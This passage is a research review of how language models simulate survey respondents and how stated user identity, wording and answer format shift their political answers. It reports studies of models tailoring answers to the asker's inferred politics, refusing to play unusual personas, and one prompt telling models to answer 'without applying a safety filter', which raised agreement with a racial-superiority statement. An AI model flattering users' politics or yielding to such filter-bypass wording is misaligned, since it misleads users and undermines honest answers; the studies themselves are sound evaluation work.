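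Variety within a group can disappear without the gap between parties growing. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) told people that one defendant in a robbery trial had confessed, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how much more likely this made them to find his co-defendant guilty. Three models then rated the confession as jurors with the same sex, ethnicity, party, income and education as the real participants.

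In two versions of the case, George admitted having an accomplice but didn't name William. In those versions, Claude Sonnet 4's ratings for jurors with the same level of education had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.7, compared with 2.2 to 2.7 for people. Its average rating was just under 2, while people's was about 6. But no model changed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half a point across the four versions of the case. Harrington and Stillwell suggest this is because the case had no obvious partisan side.

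They also argue that a juror's identity sometimes determined the models' ratings. When George named William, GPT-4.1 gave a rating of 9 for all 46 Black jurors. But it also gave a 9 for all 33 jurors with only a high school diploma and for everyone earning between $50,000 and $100,000, so a simpler explanation is that it gave a 9 for nearly everyone.

### Outsiders' views and stereotypes

A model given a persona can also misrepresent a group by answering as outsiders imagine its members would. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that this results from the training data. People seldom mention their own race or disability when they write about something else, and as a result a lot of the text that names a group is written by outsiders.

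To test this, the researchers collected answers from 3,200 Americans. Some wrote as members of a group, and others wrote as they thought a member would. For each of four models, the researchers then used six measures of similarity to check which set its answers resembled more.

When asked what life is like for members of the group, white personas gave answers closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 comparisons for personas with impaired vision and in 16 for non-binary personas. Black personas didn't show such a consistent pattern. On political questions, white personas' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations in only 15 of 48 comparisons, so the problem depends on the question as well as the group.

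All four models also gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. When the researchers placed the answers on five-point scales, 100 replies from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards likely text. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained only to predict text does best by matching how often each answer occurs. For example, if 75 per cent of writers in some context support a reform, the model does best by giving support a 75 per cent probability.

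Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had five openly available models write self-descriptions as people of different races and genders, to see which groups the models stereotype most. The descriptions were most stereotyped and least varied for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas. Descriptions for Black personas often contained words such as "resilience" and "strength". The prompts were in English, but up to 10.5 per cent of the descriptions for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for other groups.

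The ranking differed on 100 questions from the American Trends Panel. The best of the five models, OLMo-2 7B, matched Black respondents most closely, with an average Wasserstein distance of about 0.12, and white respondents least closely, at 0.15 to 0.16. A group's personas can therefore describe themselves in clichés and still answer survey questions fairly accurately.

A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, often identified a group's most popular answer. But in 88 per cent of cases it put more than 99.9 per cent of the probability on one option, and its answers were further from those of real respondents than random answers were.

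### Personas whose traits pull in different directions

Many people hold opinions that are unusual for their party. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, found that 44.5 per cent of American liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

They tested whether models can express such people's views by giving each persona an identity and an opinion. Some pairs were incongruous, meaning that people with that identity are less likely to hold that opinion. Examples include a liberal who supports more military spending and a white person who thinks it "not at all likely" that Black Americans will eventually have equal rights. Seven models wrote statements for each persona, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion.

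| Type of identity | Typical opinion | Incongruous opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

About a quarter of the statements for politically incongruous personas supported the other side, even though the prompt stated the persona's opinion outright. A Republican who favours sentencing reform would be one such persona. Survey personas usually state a person's party but not their opinion on the question, so they give the models even less basis for departing from the party's usual answer.

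Models tuned on human preferences followed the assigned opinions more often, but the statements they wrote for a persona were up to 58 per cent less varied. Some of the lost variety may therefore come from tuning rather than from learning to predict text.

A Black conservative is a different case because the conflict is between two identities that suggest different answers. Liu and colleagues didn't test such combinations, but the ANES comparison included Black Republicans, who were among the groups whose feelings GPT-3.5 exaggerated most. Such errors are easy to miss because surveys reach so few Black Republicans.

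Some models refuse to play unusual personas. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a model that refused to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant because the traits seemed contradictory. If refusals like this remove unusual people from a silicon sample, the remaining personas will vary less than the population does.

Training on real answers helps somewhat. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on the backgrounds and answers of American Trends Panel members, then had the models predict other members' answers. Average accuracy rose from about 28 per cent to between 38 and 41 per cent.

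This average mixes typical and unusual opinions, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from people whose opinions differ from their group's. On the politics questions, all three models scored exactly 13.8 per cent before training, which suggests that each gave nearly everyone the same answers. Learning which answers are common would have raised their scores even if the models had learned nothing about people with unusual opinions.

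### Names, interviews and fewer political details

Replacing a label with a name is one way to avoid stereotypes. When Wang and colleagues used names such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of "Black man", the answers of Black personas usually moved closer to those of real Black participants. Names helped less with white personas.

But a name may reduce stereotyping partly by making race affect the model's answers less. Giorgi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit and Implicit Large Language Model Personas*, had GPT-4o judge whether social media posts were offensive. When a label stated the persona's race, GPT-4o judged more posts offensive as a Black persona than as a white one, which matches earlier research on real people. When only a name implied race, there was no reliable difference, so a researcher using names to avoid stereotypes would also have missed this racial difference.

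Lutz and colleagues also found that using names reduced stereotypes in self-descriptions but didn't bring OLMo-2 7B's survey answers closer to people's. The interview format brought them slightly closer, reducing the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when the persona's race and gender were stated explicitly.

Another approach is to leave some political details out of the personas. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, every Democratic persona described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican persona said the same of Democrats. Removing political statements from the personas made them less extreme. But once enough were removed, the difference between how personas treated their own side and the other became smaller than in real people. No version matched all three of the study's human benchmarks.

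### Life stories, temperature and stable differences

Bang and colleagues compared several remedies on the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. Its questions covered subjects such as crime, guns, abortion and income inequality. They adjusted the answers to match the survey's overall results, then measured the remaining party gap.

They also measured consistency, or how closely a persona's answers agree when the model answers the same question twice. In the table, 1 is the human level for both measures. A persona can score above 1 on consistency because the human figure comes from people interviewed twice, two years apart, and some of them had changed their minds in between.

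| Persona | Party gap, Qwen | Consistency, Qwen | Party gap, Gemma | Consistency, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of traits | 1.18 | 0.62 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| List of traits, higher temperature | 0.99 | 0.42 | 1.46 | 1.12 |
| Instruction that people hold mixed views | 1.16 | 0.59 | 1.25 | 0.97 |
| First-person description of the traits | 1.37 | 0.55 | 1.91 | 1.22 |
| Life story written to fit the traits | 1.12 | 0.55 | 1.52 | 1.19 |
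| Life story matched to a respondent | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Fixed personal differences | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 1.24 |

Raising the temperature gave Qwen almost exactly the right party gap, but only by making each persona's answers more random. It hardly affected Gemma. Wang and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 produced nonsense at a temperature of 1.4, while its answers were still less varied than people's on most measures.

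The randomness matters to researchers who want to follow opinions over time. In another survey, people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, and 8.1 per cent of their answers moved to the other side of the scale. With the usual remedies, 15 to 18 per cent of the answers from Qwen's personas did so. A simulated study would therefore show about twice as much change as really occurred.

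Life stories written as first-person descriptions widened the party gap in both models, while matched life stories shrank it to less than half its real size. The matched stories came from tuned models, but Moon and colleagues designed the method for base models, so this result is not a fair test of their original method.

The last row is Bang and colleagues' own method, which randomly gives each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some views that differ from its party's, then keeps them fixed. For example, a persona might be "noticeably more liberal" on crime than most people who share its politics. Among methods compared at the same level of consistency, this one came closest to the real correlations between people's answers in all six combinations of model and survey.

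It also made the party gap too small, as the table shows. The researchers can correct this by adjusting the answers to match the real results for each party, but that requires existing poll results for the same question, broken down by party. The silicon sample could then add information about how answers correlate, but not about the size of the party gap.

Training existing models further on human answers (fine-tuning) has had mixed results. Bang and colleagues cite work by Joseph Suh and others in which fine-tuning on survey data brought models' answers closer to people's. They also cite a 2026 study by Tristan Williams and others in which neither personas nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey.

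Harrington and Stillwell fine-tuned a small model on about 1,200 answers from their mock jurors. They report that its error fell from 40 per cent to under 10 for some groups, but they had not yet tested it on a separate group of people. Their training examples paired each question with the average or most common human answer, which can teach a model a group's typical answer but leaves out the disagreement within the group.

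### When only the direction matters

*Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) defends simulations as a complement to human data and a way to try out ideas. For these uses, a researcher may need only the direction of a difference, such as which party is more favourable to a reform or which of two messages works better. The direction is the same whether the gap is 90 points or 40.

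Some evidence supports this defence. Bang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which people read news-style messages about crime, terrorism, health care or the economy and then gave their views on federal spending. Qwen's personas reproduced the pattern of effects well, with a correlation of 0.85. But a message changed the personas' views on its own topic by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for people. The personas could have helped someone choose a message, but not predict how much it would change opinion.

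Researchers who use persona answers to plan a real study may survey too few people. In the ANES comparison, based on the persona answers, a survey would need only 33 people for a 99 per cent chance of detecting that hostility between the parties had grown since 2012. This number was too low because the personas exaggerated the change and understated the variation between people. With the real figures, the same calculation gives about 300. A survey of 33 people would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the real change.

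Personas can also get the direction of a group difference wrong, particularly when the real difference is small or the trait isn't political. On the most divisive question in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, about environmental policy, the personas put demographic groups in the right order in only 10 of 22 comparisons. In the jury study, real Republicans rated the confession 0.32 points more incriminating than Democrats did, while Gemini 2.5's Republican personas rated it 0.17 points less incriminating than its Democratic personas did. The human difference is small enough to be partly chance, but a researcher with only the personas would not have known that.

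The size of a minority can also matter, not just which party is more favourable. In the invented example, Democrats are more favourable to sentencing reform than Republicans among both real respondents and personas. But more than a third of real Republicans support it, compared with only one in twelve Republican personas, so a legislator who relied on the personas would underestimate Republican support.

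## How the stated identity of the questioner changes answers

Few ordinary users write persona prompts, but many mention something about themselves before asking a question, for example that they vote Republican or used to be police officers. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model adjusts its answer to please the person asking.

People also answer survey questions differently depending on who seems to be asking, which pollsters call the interviewer effect. In 1988 Barbara Anderson and others published a study of how the interviewer's race affected Black Americans' answers about race in the national election studies. A survey prompt has no interviewer in this sense, but its wording may still suggest one to the model.

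### The same questions from different askers

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested how much the political lean of a model's answers depends on who is asking. In April 2026 they gave six models three questionnaires: the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew quiz that sorts people into political types, and 1,540 American Trends Panel items. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. With a default prompt, all six leaned left on all three questionnaires.

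The researchers then repeated the two shorter questionnaires and the 500 panel items on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. They compared the default prompt with five cues about who was asking, leaving the questions and answer options unchanged. The whole experiment produced 30,990 responses. The table shows how often the models' answers to the 500 items were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. Each range runs from the model with the lowest rate to the one with the highest.

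| Asker | Sentence before the question | Items closer to Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question." | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." | 14–43% |

The share of Democratic answers fell furthest in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to 14 or 15 per cent for the conservative asker. On the Political Compass Test, which the researchers scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 went from −1.07 to +0.47. GPT-4o was the only model that stayed left of centre, moving from −1.12 to −0.50. Telling the models that the asker was a university researcher changed the share of Democratic answers by no more than five points, so introducing the asker doesn't cause the shift by itself.

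Törnberg and Schimmel reran the default prompt and the two party cues three times on the 500 items, and once more at temperature zero. The difference between the effects of the two party cues hardly changed, so chance variation between replies does not explain the result either.

Some of the Political Compass propositions concern punishment and race, including the claims that the death penalty should be an option for the most serious crimes, that punishment should matter more than rehabilitation, and that "our race" has many superior qualities. The supplement lists these items but reports scores only for the whole test, so it doesn't show whether a conservative asker might change answers on punishment more or less than answers on other subjects.

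### The eightfold difference

Törnberg and Schimmel found that the conservative cue moved answers about eight times as far as the progressive one. The conservative cue brought the models' answers 0.081 closer to Republicans' on average, measured by Wasserstein distance, while the progressive cue brought them 0.010 closer to Democrats'.

A model that already answers like a Democrat has little room to move further left, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge. The distance measure makes this ceiling lower still, because each model gave one answer per item in the main experiment, and one answer can never match a divided group exactly. Take again the invented item that illustrated the Wasserstein distance, where Democrats split 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent over the four options and Republicans 10, 20, 30 and 40:

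| Model's answer | Distance from Democrats | Distance from Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Option 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Option 3 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

If the model chooses option 2 by default, moving one step to option 3 for a conservative asker brings it 0.13 closer to Republicans, but moving one step to option 1 for a progressive asker brings it no closer to Democrats. The measure therefore records only the adjustment for the conservative asker, even though the model adjusted equally to both.

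The ratio is also unstable because the smaller number is close to zero. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs instead of using one, the progressive cue no longer brought the answers closer to Democrats' on average, so dividing by its effect would give no meaningful ratio.

The two cues' effects are closer to equal when items are counted and each shift is compared with the largest shift possible in that direction. Using the middle of each range, the progressive cue raised the share of Democratic answers from about 74 to 89 per cent, which is 58 per cent of the way to 100. The conservative cue lowered it from about 74 to 29 per cent, which is 61 per cent of the way to zero.

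The large shift for a conservative asker doesn't depend on this, since most answers did change from the Democratic side to the Republican side. But the factor of eight is poor evidence that models are more sycophantic toward conservatives than toward progressives.

### The answer the asker wants

Törnberg and Schimmel also suspected that the default prompt implies a left-leaning asker. On the 30 most partisan panel items, they had each model choose the option the asker wanted to hear and then give its own answer. With the default prompt, the models chose the option most typical of Democrats as the asker's preference 75 per cent of the time and the one most typical of Republicans 11 per cent. The models chose the Democratic option 87 per cent of the time for the progressive asker and 19 per cent for the conservative one.

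When asked who was probably asking the question, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 per cent of 353 descriptions, usually because of the multiple-choice format. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits of political bias partly measure how models adapt to such a questioner.

One of their own results weakens this conclusion. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models placed the default asker at 3.9 on average, almost in the middle. If they classify the asker as a moderate, it is unclear why they would predict that this person wants a Democratic answer. They may instead have named the option they would give as correct. Each model also gave both answers in the same reply, so the first could have influenced the second.

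Törnberg and Schimmel ran a more direct test on the same 30 items by replacing the supposed academic with askers who introduced themselves as an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework and a retiree filling in a survey. The table gives the average distance from Democrats' answers.

| Asker | Distance from Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 0.26 |
| Student | 0.25 |
| Retiree | 0.29 |
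| Ordinary American | 0.29 |
| Conservative Republican | 0.72 |

Saying that the questioner was an ordinary American or a retiree moved the answers only slightly. GPT-5 was a partial exception, as its distance rose from 0.17 to 0.32 for the ordinary American and 0.29 for the retiree. Both identities should have reduced the tilt a lot if it came mainly from models answering as though a left-leaning academic were asking. Most of the default tilt therefore seems to have another source, unless the models also associate these identities with a preference for Democratic answers.

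### Pleasing the asker or answering as the asker

The wording of the party cues might also explain the main result. In "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the opening phrase describes the asker. But many persona prompts use similar words, so a model could interpret the sentence as a request for a conservative Republican's view. It would then be adopting a persona rather than tailoring its answer to the asker.

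Törnberg and Schimmel accept that role-playing probably explains some of the shift, but they argue that it can't explain all of it. One of their two reasons is that models predict a Democratic answer from the default asker, even though the default prompt contains nothing like an instruction to play a part. But this evidence concerns only the default prompt and doesn't show how models interpret the conservative cue.

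Their other reason is that models further left by default tended to move further right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They argue that if the models had firm ideologies, the most left-leaning ones should have moved least.

With only six models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. It is also partly built in, because the same number appears in both quantities:

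default lean = **default distance from Republicans** − default distance from Democrats

rightward shift = **default distance from Republicans** − distance from Republicans with the conservative cue

A model that starts far from Republicans will tend to score high on both. Suppose one model starts at 0.35 and another at 0.25, and both end at 0.20 because they give typical Republican answers. The first has moved 0.15 and the second 0.05. This would happen whether the models were flattering a Republican or imitating one, so the correlation can't be used to tell the two apart.

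A German experiment suggests that models may respond similarly whether a prompt gives the user an identity or assigns one to the model. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) gave six models 418 statements from a German voting-advice website. Some prompts began "I am" and others "You are", followed by the name, party and other details of a leading politician. The researchers expected the models to keep more of their usual positions with "I am" but found no notable difference, so they described the change in answers as personalisation rather than sycophancy. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now old, and well-known politicians may be unusually easy to imitate.

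The best evidence in Törnberg and Schimmel's favour comes from a cue they give little attention. In one condition, the asker was introduced as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, "studying policy attitudes". This also moved answers to the right, though less than the conservative Republican cue did, even though the prompt included no request for a conservative's view. A researcher from the progressive Center for American Progress had little effect. Models therefore do respond to who is asking, but the full drop to between 14 and 43 per cent probably overstates how much.

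### Biographies and stated opinions

Other studies describe the user in ways that are harder to mistake for an instruction. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) put short user biographies before questions based on American, British and Australian election surveys. In the eight models analysed, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. The gap was smallest for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

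The user's race made very little difference to the answers. Ideology accounted for 10 to 37 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, while race, gender, age and education each accounted for less than 2 per cent. These models showed little sign of the race-of-interviewer effect that Anderson and others looked for in people. But the topics, which included immigration, abortion and gun control, did not cover policing or racial justice in the United States, where such an effect would be most likely.

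Even when a prompt clearly describes the user, a model's answer may not be sycophantic. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested 13 models on questions about subjects such as welfare and energy. They gave the models a description of the user's political type, an opinion in the user's own words, or both. Three models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored the replies from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

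All 13 models shifted their answers towards the views they associated with the user's stated type. The models that shifted most in response to a type tended to shift least when the user expressed an opinion. For example, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, moved strongly to the right for conservative types but moved left when a user without a stated type expressed a right-leaning opinion.

When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, answers from Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each moved about seven points to the right. The models seem to have given the answers expected of a typical conservative instead of agreeing with the user, which is closer to stereotyping than to flattery. The size of the shift is uncertain because the judges agreed less often when a prompt included both the user's identity and an opinion.

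Users can also reveal their politics gradually. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda 2026), scripted users chatted with six systems and stated their views on a topic before asking for the system's position. On abortion, GPT-5.5 averaged 6.8 on a scale from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal) when it had no information about the user. Its average rose by 1.6 points to 8.4 for strongly liberal users and fell by 2.0 points to 4.8 for strongly conservative ones.

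The other systems refused to take a position on abortion in at least three-quarters of their answers, though the rate sometimes depended on the user. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. Google's Gemma 4 31B never took one. All six systems adjusted their answers to the user's taste when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the refusals on abortion don't come from an inability to adapt.

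### ChatGPT users before the 2026 midterm elections

The users in all of these experiments were invented. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers instead recruited 160 Americans who already used ChatGPT. They lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, a browser extension sent ChatGPT questions about the election from the participants' own accounts.

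The researchers asked ChatGPT each question four times, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two models from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory. Because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, the researchers repeated each question under each setting to check whether answers differed more between settings than within them.

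The extra difference was small, at 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own side. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on. The researchers attribute the slant mainly to what the answers emphasised.

Some individual changes were much larger. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

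The average is probably small partly because most people don't tell ChatGPT their party before asking a question, and its memory may hold recipes, homework and travel plans but few clues to their politics. If memory revealed the politics of one user in five, and answers to those users moved by half a standard deviation, the average shift over all users would be 0.10 standard deviations.

An earlier study, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), supports this explanation. The researchers collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students. Two models then explained a possible government policy on each of ten topics, including criminal justice, with and without access to a student's conversations. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding the conversations made no clear difference overall, but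 the match improved when the model could accurately guess the student's politics.

Political clues throughout a conversation can change answers more consistently. In *AI Pandering* (2026), language models played users who argued about immigration, election integrity or vaccine safety without naming their ideology. ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. This is how often the chatbots moved rather than how far, so it doesn't contradict the small average shift in the Princeton audit.

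The kind of question also matters. Törnberg and Schimmel chose the most divisive items and made the models pick one option, so even a slight change of leaning could turn a Democratic answer into a Republican one. Many of the Princeton questions were factual, such as where the Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption, and ChatGPT could answer at length. The two studies also used different models and measures, so their results don't show how much each difference contributes.

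With memory off, ChatGPT often still has access to the user's full name and approximate location, so comparing answers with memory on and off misses any effect these have on both sets. The Algorithms+Elections Project calls its analysis preliminary and warns that the numbers may change as it refines its methods and data.

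## Effects of wording, answer format and choice of questionnaire

Even when a prompt contains no hints about the asker, its wording, the order of the answers and the choice of questions can each exaggerate or hide a political leaning. Some of these choices can also produce an apparent leaning when the model's answers don't depend on the content of the questions.

### Paraphrases

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 papers that had given language models the Political Compass Test. Only three had checked whether the results held when the prompt changed. Röttger and colleagues then wrote ten versions of the opening question that differed only slightly, such as by using "view" instead of "opinion", and gave them to two models. The table shows results for two wordings per model. Negative numbers mean left on one axis and libertarian on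 the other.

| Model | Wording | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Asks for its "perspective" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Asks how it "perceives" the proposition | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Asks how it "perceives" the proposition | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Tells it to "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |

Changing the wording moved GPT-3.5 and Mistral about three points each on axes 20 points long. That is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart, but the chart placed them less than three points apart. Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter under all ten wordings, but GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14. The wording with "perceives" gave Mistral its more left-wing economic score and GPT-3.5 its less left-wing one, so no single wording can be treated as neutral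 for every model.

A check on newer models found more stability. Aldahoul and colleagues repeated their 92 CES items from 2022 and 2024 under five other prompts and measured agreement with the original answers using Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model supports half the proposals under each of two wordings, unrelated answers would match 50 per cent of the time. A match of 90 per cent therefore gives a chance-corrected agreement of (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

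Three of the prompts kept the voter role and changed the verb, for example from "pretend" to "imagine". Another dropped the role, and the last asked for an answer "as an LLM". The table's last column shows the share of items on which models chose a side.

| Prompt | Kappa, 33 models | Kappa, all models | Items answered, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter role, reworded | 0.77 | 0.67 | 87% |
| No role | 0.72 | 0.62 | 81% |
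| "As an LLM" | 0.62 | 0.53 | 74% |

Aldahoul and colleagues emphasise the first column and describe its first two figures as about 0.7. That column covers only models that took a side on at least half the items under every prompt, so it leaves out models that responded to a prompt by declining to answer. Phi 4, for instance, gave usable answers to 27 per cent of items when prompted to answer "as an LLM".

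For a model that supports half the proposals, a kappa of 0.77 means that about one answer in nine changes when questions are reworded. Kappa doesn't show the direction of the changes, and the overall tilt stays the same if equal numbers go each way. At that rate, rewording would change about one of the eight policing answers, which matters because a model's position on policing is based on so few items.

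Running models at temperature zero, as both studies did, can make this problem worse because the model always gives its most likely answer. If rewording a question lowers the probability of a "support" answer from 52 to 48 per cent, the model's answer flips even though the probability has hardly changed.

### Option order and preferred letters

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models 25 census questions and found that every model favoured the option labelled "A". The preference remained when "A" was not listed first, so it differs from people's tendency to choose whatever they read first. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

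Their remedy is to ask each question with the answers in every possible order and average the results. Here is how that works for a proposal to ban police chokeholds, with invented numbers:

| Options shown | Support | Oppose | Chose "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Support, B. Oppose | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| A. Oppose, B. Support | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Average | 65% | 35% | 75% |

A researcher would report overwhelming support using only the first order, but a majority against using only the second. Averaged over the two orders, support is 65 per cent. The model chose "A" 75 per cent of the time, 25 points more than a model with no letter preference would.

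When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over different orders of the answer options, the base models' answers were split almost evenly on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer "no". Such a model will seem closest to whichever group has the most evenly divided answers. They found the same pattern on opinion surveys from earlier studies, which may explain why base models seemed closest to moderates in 2023.

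Averaging over the two answer orders can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model would support a chokehold ban 73 per cent of the time (log odds of 1) if the answer labels had no effect, but its preference for "A" shifts the log odds by 5 towards whichever answer has that label. Support is then 99.8 per cent when "A" is the answer in favour of the ban and 1.8 per cent when "A" is the answer against it, which averages to 51 per cent. The average is close to even, although the model favours the ban, because its preference for "A" is much stronger.

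Larger tuned models usually change their answers less when the options are reordered. When Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the answer options for the 2022 CES items, agreement between GPT-4o's answers across orderings was 0.97 on a measure similar to kappa, compared with 0.60 for Mistral Small and about zero for the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. The base version of Mistral Nemo chose the first option on every item, whether it was "Support" or "Oppose".

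A model that always chose the first option would appear strongly ideological on the policing items. Liberals tend to favour seven of the eight proposals, the exception being the one to put 10 per cent more police on the street. The model would therefore give seven liberal answers when "Support" came first and seven conservative ones when "Oppose" did. Averaging over both orders cancels this effect, but it doesn't correct for a model that says "Support" wherever the word appears. Detecting that requires a set of proposals in which support is the liberal answer about as often as the conservative one.

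### Three hundred versions of one test

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, varied many of these features at once. They gave the Political Compass Test to four Gemma 3 and four Qwen 3 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in 14 languages, and varied the introduction, instruction, answer labels, option order and the models' numerical precision. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sampled 300 for each model, precision level and persona, with each language appearing about 21 times.

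Debevc and colleagues first worked out the test's unpublished scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers to its website. Under this formula, a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, well on the authoritarian side. To cancel this effect, they alternated the normal arrangement with three others that reversed the answers, the labels, or both, so that a model following only positions or labels would end up at the centre.

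Language was among the strongest influences on the scores, often shifting them by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction, the labels and the order of the options also measurably affected the scores. Numerical precision mattered least in the larger models.

The larger models still leaned libertarian-left on average. Gemma 3 27B did so on about 70 per cent of items on both the economic and social axes, and Qwen 3 32B on 67 per cent of economic items and 69 per cent of social ones. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored 50 per cent on both axes. Answers unrelated to the questions would produce the same score, so its position near the centre does not indicate centrist views.

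The researchers also assigned five political personas. The larger models' answers mostly shifted as intended, except when the models were told to be authoritarian and left-wing. With that persona, and leaving out the 1B model, 74 per cent of answers on economic items were left-wing, but only 48 per cent of answers on social items were authoritarian. Several failures concerned race and punishment. Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to class solidarity, and rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation.

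Refusals don't explain this, since a search for refusal phrases found them in only 0.04 per cent of the written explanations on social items. The test may be partly responsible, because it counts belief in racial superiority as authoritarian, and a convinced socialist could reject that belief and still want a powerful state. Choosing rehabilitation over punishment is harder to reconcile with the persona.

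One introduction included an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models had no persona and wrote a reply before choosing, this instruction raised agreement with the racial-superiority statement by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-point scale, with increases in all 12 model versions tested. It also raised agreement with a statement about astrology by 1.20 steps. A general readiness to agree explains both increases, rather than hidden racism exposed by the instruction.

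### Forced choices, free replies and refusals

Most of these results come from prompts that push a model to choose. Ten of the 12 papers that Röttger and colleagues reviewed used such prompts. When the researchers showed ten models the four options without telling them to pick one, even the most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions, and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers.

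The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. Ninety-five stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, but only six were outright refusals. Sixty-three set out arguments for both sides and 22 argued for one side, so treating all invalid replies as missing data would discard a lot of political content.

More forceful instructions worked on only some models. Adding "or I will lose my job" got a valid answer from GPT-3.5 nearly every time, but the two GPT-4 models still gave few or none, and the Llama 2 models mostly stopped answering. A comparison based on forced answers can therefore cover only the models that respond to such instructions.

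How often some newer models refuse to answer also depends on how much text they are given. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked models to vote on Swiss referendums. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 per cent of the time when given a short German summary, but 13 per cent when given the full official booklet. Grok 4.20, by contrast, refused more often when given more text.

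How researchers score missing answers can change a model's measured political lean. In a separate test with a Swiss policy questionnaire, Barmettler counted each missing answer as the midpoint of the scale, which pulls a model's score towards the centre. The models still leaned left, as they did when Barmettler used other values for the missing answers.

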